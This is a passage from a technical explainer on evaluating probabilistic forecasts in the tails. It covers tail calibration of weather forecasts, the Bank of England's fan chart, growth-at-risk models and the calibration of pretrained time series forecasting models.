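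twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The forecaster concentrates on values above r by setting w(x) to 1 from r upwards and to 0 below. When the outcome is below r, the score is the integral of (1 − F(x))² above r. Exaggerated probabilities of high values therefore worsen the score on every such day, which puts the extremist back in last place in the table.

The weighting removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it does not make tail errors easy to see. In the earlier example of a Gaussian forecast for Student-t outcomes, an event with a stated probability of 0.1% had a true probability of 0.52%. The Brier score measures the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

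p(1 − p) + (p′ − p)²,

where p is the true probability and p′ the stated one. The first term is 0.0052 and the second only 0.000018, so an error by a factor of five raises the score by 0.3%. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds above r. With r at the Gaussian's 99% quantile, it is about 0.25% worse for the Gaussian than for the correct Student-t. The ordinary CRPS was half a percent worse.

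No choice of score solves this completely. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. It also shows that using several scores together doesn't help.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues instead check the tail's calibration directly, in two parts. The first is how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t:

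occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / Σ(1 − Fᵢ(t)).

The sum includes the stated exceedance probabilities from all forecasts, even those for quiet days. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts give exceedances too little probability. In the Student-t example, the Gaussian has an expected ratio of 5.2 at its 99.9% quantile. With enough exceedances to count, a forecaster would notice this error, although it barely changes the scores.

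The second part checks the size of the exceedances. For each outcome y above t, the forecaster calculates

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

If the forecast put 2% of its probability above t and 0.5% above y, the value is 0.75. For calibrated forecasts, these values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The calculation uses only cases where an extreme occurred, but it avoids the dilemma because it compares each outcome with the part of the forecast above t.

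As with the ordinary PIT check, pooled past observations can pass both parts, so comparing calibrated forecasts still requires a proper score.

Allen and colleagues applied the checks to one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 central European stations in 2017 and 2018. They corrected the IFS ensemble with a censored logistic distribution and with a censored GEV. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, and both looked calibrated overall. But at 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 99% and 99.5% quantiles of past rainfall, the logistic tail was much too light. The GEV forecasts were close to calibrated there.

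Formal tests at the 5% level rejected the GEV's forecasts of how far rainfall exceeded 5 and 10 mm, and of how often it exceeded 15 mm. With 81,548 forecasts, such tests can detect very small errors. They also assumed that cases were independent, although neighbouring stations often have heavy rain on the same day. Here the choice of distribution family affected the tail far more than the average score indicated.

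### Heat records, heavy rain and strong wind

Wessel and colleagues used these methods to compare physical and machine-learned ensembles on temperatures over land worldwide in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. WeatherGen is based on GenCast, and WeatherNext 2 is a newer Google model trained on the CRPS. The CRPS gains in the table are relative to the raw IFS ensemble, for forecasts three days ahead.

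| Forecast | CRPS gain | Occurrence ratio for records | Share of records above every member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw IFS | | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| IFS with Gaussian EMOS | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The forecasts predicted too few records before the Gaussian correction and too many after it, when their probabilities implied 39% more records than occurred. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian tail is too heavy for record temperatures, though it is usually too light. But the corrected forecasts also predicted 12% too many exceedances of the 90% quantile, so too warm a mean or too large a variance probably contributed.

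The last column is an example of the forecaster's dilemma because it counts only records that happened. By that measure, the Gaussian correction is as good as the machine-learned ensembles. On the Brier score for records, which also counts false alarms, the Gaussian correction improved on the raw IFS by 14%, compared with 21% for WeatherGen and 24% for WeatherNext 2. Only 2% of all outcomes should exceed every member of a perfect 50-member ensemble, but a larger share of records would, because records are more common among unexpectedly high outcomes.

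WeatherNext 2 also shows that training on the CRPS does not always produce a poor tail, even though the score is only weakly sensitive to tail errors. The logistic rainfall correction was also fitted by minimizing the CRPS, but its distribution family could not represent the right tail.

Earlier in 2026, Zhang and co-authors concluded that machine-learned models underestimate heat records. Wessel and colleagues object that the models in that comparison were mostly trained on squared error to issue a single forecast, which estimates the mean of the possible outcomes, while the physical benchmark simulated one possible outcome. A mean should rarely reach a record, so a mean forecast that falls short of one isn't evidence that the model is bad.

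The success with heat does not extend to every variable. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) found that both the physical ensemble and ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble produced strong winds and heavy rain less often than observed. The machine-learned ensemble had the larger deficit, although it represented cold extremes best. For rain, the paper names that ensemble's coarser grid as the likely cause. ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* announces a second version of the machine-learned ensemble with more variables and better physical consistency. Both kinds of ensemble still need statistical correction because they often have systematic errors, according to *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026).

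## Economic growth and recession risk: skewness with few observations

Weather services can test their tail forecasts on tens of thousands of cases. Economic forecasters get four new growth figures a year and perhaps one recession a decade, so they have far less evidence on whether a skewed forecast distribution beats a Gaussian. Central banks still want skewed distributions because the risks they discuss often lie mostly on one side.

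In 1997, for example, several British building societies became banks, giving consumers windfall gains. The Bank of England expected people to spend only a small part of the money in the first year. Spending was much more likely to exceed that amount than to fall short of it, and a symmetric interval around the central forecast cannot represent this skewed risk.

### The Bank of England's fan chart

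Until 1996, the Bank of England published its inflation forecast as a line with a shaded band that extended above and below it by the average absolute error of the previous ten years' forecasts. Such a band covers about 57% of outcomes if errors are Gaussian. Britton, Fisher and Whitley (1998), in *The Inflation Report projections*, explain that readers concentrated on the line and often mistook the edges of the band for limits on possible outcomes. In February 1996, the Bank switched to a fan chart, which shows a whole forecast distribution for each quarter.

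The chart uses a two-piece Gaussian. It joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another at a common peak μ:

f(x) = A exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ₁²) for x ≤ μ, and A exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ₂²) for x > μ.

The factor A = √(2/π)/(σ₁ + σ₂) makes the total probability 1. The peak is the mode, the most likely value. The mean lies above it by √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁), or about 0.8 times the difference in widths.

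The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, chose the mode, the variance and the gap between mean and mode by judgement. For the variance, it started from past forecast errors and adjusted their variance. For the skew, staff simulated an alternative assumption and the committee gave it a probability weight. Suppose the mode is 2.5% and the committee gives a 40% weight to an alternative that would add one percentage point to inflation. The mean is then 2.9%. With a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the distribution's widths are 1.0 below the mode and 1.5 above it, and inflation has a 60% chance of exceeding the mode. The chart's outermost band contains 90% of the distribution and runs from 0.9% to 5.0%. The Bank drew its bands between points of equal density, so 4% of the probability lies below this band and 6% above it.

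Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to using the mode as the central projection because it underestimates average inflation when the risks are to the upside, by 0.4 points in the example. The mode is the best single forecast only for someone who considers all misses equally bad, however large. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, an early evaluation, found the charts well calibrated for the current quarter but less so a year ahead.

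The Bank still relied on the skew in November 2022, when Deputy Governor Ramsden said it was using a "historically large skew" to quantify upside inflation risk (quoted in Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*). Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and recommended dropping the fan chart. His other recommendations included describing uncertainty more qualitatively and adding scenarios, according to investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake's recommendations* (2024). Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarize the reactions of economists and analysts who follow the Bank.

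Scenarios now have a much larger role. In February 2026, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) used a central projection as its baseline and added scenarios for how the economy might depart from it. Reuters (2026) reported that in April the Bank presented three scenarios and no central forecast, because of uncertainty about the Iran war. In *Central reservations*, a speech at the Bank, Taylor could recall only one other such case, in May 2020. Scenarios can describe a one-sided risk, but nobody can test their calibration unless they have stated probabilities.

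### Growth-at-risk, step by step

The skew in the fan chart came from judgement. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019) instead estimated how the whole distribution of future American growth depends on financial conditions. Its data cover 172 quarters, from the start of 1973 to the end of 2015. It measured financial conditions with the National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI), a weighted average of 105 indicators from money, debt and equity markets and the banking system. Positive values mean tighter conditions than average.

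The first step is a set of quantile regressions. For each level τ, the forecaster fits a line

Q(τ) = a(τ) + b(τ) × current growth + c(τ) × NFCI

to growth over the next quarter or the next year by minimizing the pinball loss. Each level has its own coefficients, so tighter conditions can lower the 5% quantile without changing the 95% quantile. Growth-at-risk usually means the 5% quantile.

The second step turns a few quantiles into a full distribution. The forecaster fits a skewed-t distribution, with density

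f(y) = (2/σ) × t(z; ν) × T(αz√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1), where z = (y − μ)/σ.

Here t and T are the density and the cumulative probability of a Student-t, and ν is its degrees of freedom. When α is zero, T equals one half and the distribution is an ordinary Student-t, which is nearly Gaussian if ν is very large. A negative α makes the lower tail longer.

Adrian and colleagues chose the four parameters of the skewed-t to match the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles estimated by the regressions. Four parameters can match four quantiles almost exactly, so any error in the estimated quantiles carries over to the fitted curve. The regressions assume no distribution family, but every probability below the 5% quantile depends on the skewed-t.

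The lower quantiles moved strongly with financial conditions, while the upper ones stayed stable. Current growth shifted all quantiles by similar amounts, so it helped forecast the median but not the shape of the distribution. When financial conditions tightened, the median fell and the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles grew. The fitted distributions changed mostly in location and scale, and their skewness and tail-weight parameters were relatively stable.

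To test the method out of sample, Adrian and colleagues estimated it on data up to 1992 and forecast growth, then repeated this with one more quarter of data each time until 2015. The quantiles were almost the same as those from the full sample. Forecasts with the NFCI often gave the actual outcome a higher density than forecasts from current growth alone, and rarely a lower one. The forecasts were well calibrated in the lower part of the distribution, but the PIT values fell outside the confidence band in the centre. On the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2018), the economists wrote that the method would have produced "well calibrated and sharp" forecasts in real time, but the test used revised growth figures that a forecaster would not have had.

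### How symmetric shocks produce a skewed history

Adrian and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian model in which the mean and the logarithm of the variance depend on the same predictors. It reproduced the stable upper quantile and the volatile lower one, and its out-of-sample scores were only slightly worse than those of the quantile method. A kernel estimate, which assumes neither linear relationships nor a fixed distribution shape, showed the same pattern and also scored slightly worse than the quantile method.

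An example adapted from *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2022) shows how a Gaussian can do this. Suppose annualized growth is Gaussian with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 2% in normal quarters, and Gaussian with a mean of −1% and a standard deviation of 4% in stressed quarters, which make up 15% of the total.

| Quarters | 5% quantile | Mean | 95% quantile |
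| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | −0.3% | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| Stressed | −7.6% | −1.0% | 5.6% |
| All pooled | −2.8% | 2.4% | 6.2% |

Stress lowers the mean and widens the spread. Both changes lower the 5% quantile, which falls by 7.3 percentage points. The 95% quantile falls by only 0.7 points because the wider spread nearly cancels the lower mean there.

The pooled distribution is skewed even though both of its parts are symmetric. Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. For a mixture of symmetric distributions with means μ, variances σ² and overall mean m, the average cubed distance is

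E[(μ − m)³] + 3 Cov(μ, σ²).

The first term is −5.7 in the example. The second is −18.4, because the mean is low when the variance is high. With an overall standard deviation of 2.8%, the skewness is −1.1. If only the mean changed, the skewness would be −0.4, and if only the variance changed, it would be zero.

A single Gaussian with the pooled mean and standard deviation puts the 1% quantile at −4.1%, but growth falls below that in 3.3% of quarters. A Gaussian with the right mean and variance for each quarter would still be a perfect forecast, as with the calm and turbulent days in the opening section. So a skewed histogram of past growth, or a lower quantile that moves more than the upper one, is not evidence that the forecast distribution should be skewed.

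### Changing variance against free quantiles

*Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk* (Brownlees and Souza, 2021) compared quantile regressions with GARCH models, whose variance depends on past surprises, in 24 OECD countries. The two performed similarly out of sample, and the standard GARCH model was, if anything, more accurate. The quantile regressions used several proposed indicators of downside risk, including the NFCI, and did not assume a shape for the distribution, but neither feature produced a clear gain.

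Carriero and colleagues made a similar comparison between the quantile regressions of Adrian and colleagues and a vector autoregression with a different variance model. The vector autoregression predicts growth, unemployment, inflation, the interest rate and the NFCI from the past four quarters of all five. The logarithm of each variance depends on its previous value and a random shock. The forecast distributions are symmetric one quarter ahead. Carriero and colleagues used the growth figures available at the time of each forecast. The table shows how much the vector autoregression's loss differed from that of quantile regression, so negative numbers favour the vector autoregression.

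| Score | One quarter ahead, 1985–2019 | Four quarters ahead, 1985–2019 | One quarter ahead, 1985–2021 | Four quarters ahead, 1985–2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinball loss, 5% quantile | +13.5% | +1.6% | −5.9% | −7.3% |
| Pinball loss, 95% quantile | −8.7% | −12.3% | −43.3% | −39.7% |
| CRPS weighted towards low growth | −0.9% | −2.2% | −2.2% | −5.0% |
| CRPS weighted towards high growth | −7.7% | −9.7% | −16.0% | −18.0% |

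Before the pandemic, quantile regression has its best result at the 5% quantile one quarter ahead, but neither this difference nor any other in the lower tail is statistically significant. Adding 2020 and 2021 reverses the ranking at that quantile and horizon. Those eight quarters account for about two thirds of quantile regression's total one-quarter-ahead loss at the 5% quantile over 37 years, so the comparison depends heavily on a single episode.

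Quantile regression can also produce impossible forecasts, because it fits each quantile separately and they can cross when a predictor takes an extreme value. For the last quarter of 2020, after output had collapsed and rebounded in the pandemic, its 5% quantile was +13.5%, above its 95% quantile of −2.1%. The symmetric model's quantiles were extremely far apart, at −20.0% and +23.4%, but in the right order.

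Before the pandemic, the asymmetry between the tails was also weaker in real-time forecasts than in the full sample. Carriero and colleagues tracked average growth in the worst 5% and the best 5% of each forecast distribution. In one-quarter-ahead forecasts from 1985 to 2019, the quantile-regression estimate for the worst cases varied 0.8 times as much as the estimate for the best cases. In four-quarter-ahead forecasts, it varied 1.4 times as much.

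A second version of the model lets volatility affect the mean directly, which allows skewed forecasts. A test at the 5% level rejected symmetry in its growth forecasts on 7% of dates one quarter ahead and 19% four quarters ahead. For inflation, the figures were 37% and 53%, so the model can produce skewness where the data support it. The test uses draws from the model rather than actual outcomes, so it cannot rule out skewness that the model misses.

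The equal scores do not rule out skewness either. When Carriero and colleagues simulated data with strongly skewed forecast distributions, the symmetric model still did at least as well as quantile regression. Only the version of the model that allowed skewness did better than both. Quantile regression may therefore fail to improve a forecast even when the true distribution is skewed, because it estimates the skewness too imprecisely.

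Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella, in *Modeling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Downside Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion about the shape of the forecast distribution. Their model lets skewness change over time, and its forecasts of US growth are negatively skewed before and during recessions and positively skewed in expansions. They report competitive out-of-sample forecasts. Their approach is also parametric, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the distribution family needs a changing skew.

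### What the data say about higher moments

Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) measured this uncertainty most directly in *When Is Growth at Risk?* They fitted a skewed-t distribution to American growth from 1975 to 2019 and let its location, scale and skew depend on past growth and two summaries of economic data. One summary captured what real and financial indicators had in common, and the other captured what was left in the financial indicators. Bayesian estimation gave a range of plausible values for each feature of the forecast distribution in each quarter.

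Only the mean was estimated within a narrow range. The estimated probability of a recession varied a great deal, almost entirely because the mean did. Average growth in the worst 5% of cases also moved with the mean and stayed at a nearly constant distance from it. Even the sign of the average skewness was unclear, because a low location with positive skew fitted about as well as a high location with negative skew. Data from 1980 onwards, however, favoured negative skew.

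Evidence on skewness from 11 economies was mixed. The typical skew was negative in five, including the United States and Germany, and positive in six, including Britain and Italy. In most of the economies, the tails were at most moderately heavy. For the United States, the central estimate was 21.5 degrees of freedom, which is close to a Gaussian. Individual indicators did not predict changes in skewness consistently across countries.

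Plagborg-Møller and colleagues also ran quantile regressions out of sample. None of their models gave a noticeable early warning of the 2008 recession. In spring 2020, financial variables moved the forecasts in the right direction before other data did, but the forecasts still greatly underestimated the fall in output.

Nellie Liang, an economist who commented on the study, objected that its financial summary excludes everything that financial and real indicators share, which may bias the results against financial data. In her own regressions, tighter financial conditions lowered the 5% quantile of growth much more than the median, while an index of real activity moved both by similar amounts. This supports using financial conditions as a predictor but doesn't show skewness, since the Gaussian example above has the same pattern. Mark Gertler, the other commentator, thought there were too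 few data to link financial indicators precisely to the higher moments, since the United States had only one major financial crisis between the Second World War and 2020.

### Counting the recessions

In 172 quarters, about nine outcomes should fall below a correct 5% quantile. These tend to come from the same few recessions, and the United States had six recessions between 1973 and 2015. These few observations have to determine both the level of the 5% quantile and how it changes with growth and financial conditions.

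Testing the result is even harder. The out-of-sample period that Adrian and colleagues used has 92 quarters and two recessions. If quarters were independent, a correct 5% quantile would have between one and nine outcomes below it in 97% of such periods. Kupiec's test at the 5% significance level does not reject any count from two to nine, so a forecast whose 5% quantile had 10% of outcomes below it would pass 56% of the time.

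Skewness in recessions is even harder to estimate. If the 172 quarters include about 25 in recession, the sample skewness of those 25 has a standard error of almost 0.5, even for independent Gaussian data. Moderate skewness in either direction would be hard to distinguish from none.

Researchers have responded with machine-learning methods that use many more predictors, but only pooling countries adds recessions to the sample. *Investigating Growth-at-Risk Using a Multicountry Nonparametric Quantile Factor Model* combines 11 advanced economies to get more observations in the tails, and usually forecasts better than quantile models for single countries. The gain in information is smaller than the number of countries suggests, because events such as the 2008 crisis hit many of them at once. If the correlation between any two countries' tail events were 0.5, 11 countries would provide only as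 much information as 11/(1 + 10 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones.

For a single country, this favours a restricted family at the 5% level. By the standard-error formulas used earlier for stock returns, a Gaussian fitted to 172 quarters gives the 5% quantile about as precisely as a free quantile estimated from 325 quarters, provided the errors are Gaussian. At 1%, the free quantile would depend on about two observations. Free quantiles are easier to justify at 25% and 75%, where about 43 quarters lie beyond each, and they can show whether the spread changes with financial conditions.

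A forecaster can therefore start with a Gaussian or Student-t whose mean and variance depend on those conditions. A constant skew parameter is relatively easy to add, because the forecaster can estimate it from all quarters or from several countries. One country's recessions provide too little evidence to reliably estimate a skew that changes between expansions and recessions, so the forecaster also needs pooled data or an explicit judgement about the risks.

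## Pretrained forecasting models: which form of output is best calibrated

Pooling data from 11 countries gives an economist a few extra recessions to learn from. Pretrained forecasting models, also called time series foundation models, take pooling much further by training one network on series from many fields. A user can then give the network the recent history of a series outside the training data and get a forecast without fitting the network to that series. This is called zero-shot forecasting. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026), from the monitoring company Datadog, reports training its larger models on about five trillion data points, more than half of them synthetic.

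In the earlier cases, the forecaster could choose a distribution to suit the series, such as a negative binomial for spare parts or a censored GEV for rain. The maker of a pretrained model has to choose one output head for all these kinds of series before knowing what users will forecast. Perez-Diaz and colleagues consider a single parametric family hard to justify here.

### Four forms of output

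*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts current models into four groups by what the network produces.

A parametric head outputs the parameters of a distribution, and training maximizes the density that distribution gives to the observed values. Lag-Llama uses a Student-t distribution, and Toto 1.0 used a mixture of them. The first version of Moirai mixes a Student-t, a Gaussian, a log-normal and a negative binomial, with weights that change from forecast to forecast, so the same head can forecast both stock returns and sales counts.

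Amazon's Chronos-T5 divides the range of values into 4,096 bins and outputs a probability for each, much as a language model does for each possible next word. The forecast can have any number of peaks, but it cannot go beyond the outermost bins. To forecast several steps, Chronos-T5 draws a bin, adds its value to the history and repeats, just as DeepAR does with values drawn from its parametric distribution.

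Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 output quantiles directly and are trained to minimize the pinball loss. Sundial outputs only samples. It uses flow matching to turn random noise into a whole future path, and the user computes quantiles from many such paths.

| Form | Examples | What sets the far tail | Joint paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parametric density or mixture | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1, Toto 1.0 | The chosen family | If the model draws one step at a time |
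| Probabilities of bins | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS | The outermost bins | If the model draws one step at a time |
| Direct quantiles | Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 | Nothing beyond the outermost level | No |
| Generated samples | Sundial, TimeDiT | The generator and the number of draws | Yes |

### Changing only the head

Neither Amazon's experiments on six datasets nor He and Zhang's comparison of heads isolated the effect of the distribution's shape.

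Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, came much closer. They took five pretrained models, including TiRex and Chronos-Bolt (the quantile-based successor to Chronos-T5), froze everything except the head, and trained new heads on a separate collection of series. Every head for a given model therefore received the same internal states. The new heads output a Gaussian, a Student-t, a set of quantiles, or a mixture of Gaussian, Student-t, log-normal and Laplace distributions. As a control, they checked that the retrained quantile head forecast as well as the original.

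Adler and colleagues tested the models on hourly counts of online reviews, daily Walmart sales, glucose and heart-rate readings, daily crime reports in New York and monthly American patent filings. They measured the average gap between stated and actual coverage for the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. To see whether a model was over- or under-confident, they also subtracted the actual coverage of the central 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals from the stated coverage. A negative result means the intervals are too wide, so the model is under-confident.

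The Gaussian heads were consistently under-confident and in most cases worse calibrated than the rest. The Student-t, mixture and quantile heads were about equally well calibrated. All heads had similar errors in their median forecasts, so the Gaussian's problem was mainly the spread or shape of its distribution.

Adler and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian is not flexible enough. This can appear as under-confidence because of the levels they checked. A Gaussian head trained by maximum likelihood tends to match the variance of the outcomes, so when the outcomes have heavy tails, it is too wide in the middle. For the Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom from the opening section, the Gaussian's 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals cover 24%, 47%, 67% and 84% of outcomes. The signed error is −0.057 even though the mean and variance are exactly right. Beyond about the 97% quantile the same Gaussian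 is overconfident, but they could not detect this because even their separate tail check used only the 10% and 90% quantiles.

Another head, a mixture of five Gaussians, was about as well calibrated as the Student-t, but we should not conclude too much from this, for the same reason. A few overlapping Gaussians can reproduce a sharp peak and broad shoulders between the 10% and 90% quantiles, however well or badly they fit the tails.

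With their original quantile heads, the five models had average coverage errors between 0.012 and 0.077 on five of the datasets. On patents, the errors were between 0.154 and 0.259, and every model was overconfident. An ARIMA model with Gaussian quantiles did worse than the pretrained models on nearly every dataset, usually because its intervals were much too wide. The Gaussian shape cannot be the main reason, because the ARIMA intervals were also about twice as wide as they should have been on artificial Gaussian noise, for which a Gaussian forecast can be exactly right. The error must come from the estimated spread or the calculation of the quantiles, so this comparison probably makes classical Gaussian forecasts look worse than they are.

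### Fourteen models and three kinds of error

The 2026 calibration study compared 14 pretrained models on 55 combinations of dataset and sampling frequency, covering energy, traffic, weather, finance, health, sales and cloud computing. It measured calibration in three increasingly strict ways, all at the nine levels from 10% to 90%.

Let p(h, τ) be the share of outcomes h steps ahead that fall at or below the forecast quantile at level τ, and let H be the number of steps. Then

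pooled error = average over τ of | average over h of p(h, τ) − τ |,

per-horizon error = average over τ and h of | p(h, τ) − τ |.

Suppose a model's 90% quantile covers 95% of outcomes one day ahead and 85% two days ahead. The pooled coverage is 90%, so the pooled error at this level is zero, but the per-horizon error is 5 percentage points.

The quantile-conditioned error also separates forecasts by the value of the predicted quantile. Suppose the predicted 90% quantile for tomorrow's pollution covers every outcome when it is low but only 80% of outcomes when it is high, and both cases are equally common. Overall coverage at that horizon is 90%, so the per-horizon error is zero, but the conditioned error is 10 points. This difference can matter to a user who acts only on high forecasts.

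The table shows the errors of selected models in percentage points.

| Model | Form | Pooled | Per-horizon | Quantile-conditioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moirai-Large | Mixture | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Quantiles | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Quantiles | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| TabPFN-TS | Bins | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
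| Chronos-T5-Base | Bins | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | Samples | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

Estimation noise inflates the last column. It accounts for roughly half of the difference between the last two columns for Moirai and TiRex, and about three quarters for TimesFM 2.5.

Parametric mixtures and direct quantiles were the best calibrated and differed little from each other, which agrees with the head-swapping experiment. The ranking alone would be weak evidence about the form of output, because the models also differ in their networks and training data. For example, the two models that use bins differ widely in calibration, and Sundial is the only generator in the study. Chronos-Bolt has half the pooled error of Chronos-T5 and builds on the same family of language models, but Amazon also changed it to forecast up to 64 steps at once instead of one at a time.

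Sundial's 80% interval covered only 40% of outcomes. If its errors were Gaussian and correctly centred, the interval would be about 41% of the right width. Light tails inherited from Gaussian noise could not cause an error this large in the middle of the distribution. Going from 100 to 500 samples changed the errors by at most 0.2 points, so too few draws are not the cause either.

Zeros distort these measures, as they did for spare parts. At night, a perfect forecast of solar output has all its quantiles at zero, and each covers 100% of outcomes. If half of all hours are dark, this forecast has a pooled error of 25 points. The study counts an outcome equal to the quantile as covered, instead of spreading it out, as the non-randomized PIT does. In four of the 55 configurations, more than 40% of outcomes share a single value, which raises the errors of all the models.

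### What recalibration corrects

Recalibration relabels a model's quantiles without changing the network. The forecaster records how often past outcomes fell below each quantile, then uses the one that the desired share of outcomes fell below. In the earliest fifth of Chronos-2's forecasts of daily traffic speeds in Seattle, 5% of outcomes fell below the model's 2.1% quantile and 95% fell below its 97.5% quantile. Using those two quantiles as the ends of the 90% interval raised its coverage of later outcomes from 77% to 91%.

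The study applied this method, called isotonic recalibration, to the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecast windows. It fitted the new labels on the earliest 20% of windows and tested them on the rest. On average, the pooled error fell by 37%, the per-horizon error by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%. The pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM 2.5, whose errors were more uniform, and by 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models.

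With calibration windows chosen at random instead of the earliest ones, the pooled error fell by 67%. Random windows represent the test period better, so the smaller gain in the realistic test suggests that the models' errors change over time. A user would probably need to update the labels regularly.

A single set of labels cannot correct errors that differ between horizons. In the two-day example, a higher quantile would bring the second day's coverage closer to 90% but move the first day's further away. The study proves that no relabelling can bring the per-horizon error below half the original difference between the per-horizon and pooled errors.

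The smallest Moirai model was an extreme case on hourly traffic speeds in Seattle. Its pooled coverage error was only 0.8 points, but its coverage at particular hours was off by up to 38 points. Recalibration raised the per-horizon error in the later windows from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

Relabelling also fails to correct most errors that depend on the forecast value. When the same Moirai model predicted peaks in hourly pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When the small version of Chronos-T5 predicted congestion, 29% of traffic speeds exceeded its 90% quantile. Both models' forecasts were too extreme in these cases, but errors in the opposite direction at other times offset this in the averages. A forecaster could fit separate labels for each hour or for high and low forecasts, but would then have fewer past outcomes for fitting each set.

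### Why Toto gave up its Student-t mixture

Datadog replaced the Student-t mixture of Toto 1.0 with nine quantiles in Toto 2.0 because the mixture was hard to train. Khwaja and colleagues report that it became numerically unstable as the network grew and diverged when predictions approached zero, which they attribute to its variance term. One possible cause is the −log σ term in the log density of a Student-t, where σ is the scale. If a series stays flat for a while, the network can raise the density of the outcomes without limit by shrinking σ towards zero, and small changes in the network's output then cause very large changes in the loss.

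The pinball loss avoids this problem because its slope on each side of the outcome is the same whether the forecast misses by 1 or by 1,000. The model sorts its nine quantiles at the end so they cannot cross.

Other researchers have had similar trouble with mixtures. In *TailDART*, Chiang and Cambria (2026) dropped mixture heads from a small pretrained model for financial series because training was unstable and the results were not consistently better. Adler and colleagues had to replace the negative binomial in their mixture with a Laplace distribution to get training to converge.

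Toto 2.0 leads several forecasting benchmarks, but Datadog also changed the training data, the optimizer and the multi-step forecasting method, so we can't tell from the scores how much the new output head contributed. Benchmarks often approximate the CRPS with the pinball loss at a few quantile levels. If those levels run from 10% to 90%, a model isn't penalized for leaving out the tails.

A model trained only on less extreme quantiles doesn't output the 99% quantile. For users who need it, Perez-Diaz and colleagues advise retraining the model with more extreme levels rather than extrapolating. The table shows how much an extrapolated quantile depends on the assumed distribution family. All three distributions are symmetric around zero and have a 90% quantile of 10.

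| Family used to extrapolate | 80% quantile | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 6.6 | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 6.2 | 10 | 23 | 40 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 6.0 | 10 | 28 | 62 |

Within the grid, the families differ so little that a small error in the 80% quantile could lead a forecaster to choose the wrong one. At 99.9%, the largest estimate is 2.6 times the smallest. A forecaster could instead estimate the tail from past errors with the peaks-over-threshold method, but that again requires a long record of the series, which zero-shot forecasting was meant to avoid needing.

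Some quantile models go beyond the 90% quantile. The calibration study obtained the 1%, 5%, 95% and 99% quantiles from Chronos-2 as well as the usual nine. Developers can therefore train a model to predict quantiles further into the tail directly, although the 99.9% quantile remains out of range.

### Tests at 1% and 99%

The study checked the outer levels for one model of each form. The table gives the average coverage error in percentage points.

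| Model | 1% level | 10% level | 90% level | 99% level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moirai-Base | 1.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Chronos-T5-Small | 13.3 | 14.3 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| Sundial | 15.4 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 |

On average, at least 12% of outcomes fell below Chronos-T5's 1% quantile, and at least 14% fell below Sundial's. A bank that used either as its VaR model without recalibration would fail a backtest.

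Moirai and Chronos-2 have smaller errors at the outer levels, which the study takes as a sign that their calibration carries over to the tails. But an error of 1.0 point at the 1% level is as large as the stated probability itself. The error would be that large if outcomes never fell below the quantile, or if they fell below it 2% of the time. Part of the error is chance, since even a perfect 1% quantile has an average error of 0.5 points when tested on 200 independent forecasts. The results rule out failures as large as Sundial's, but they cannot distinguish a good VaR model from a poor one.

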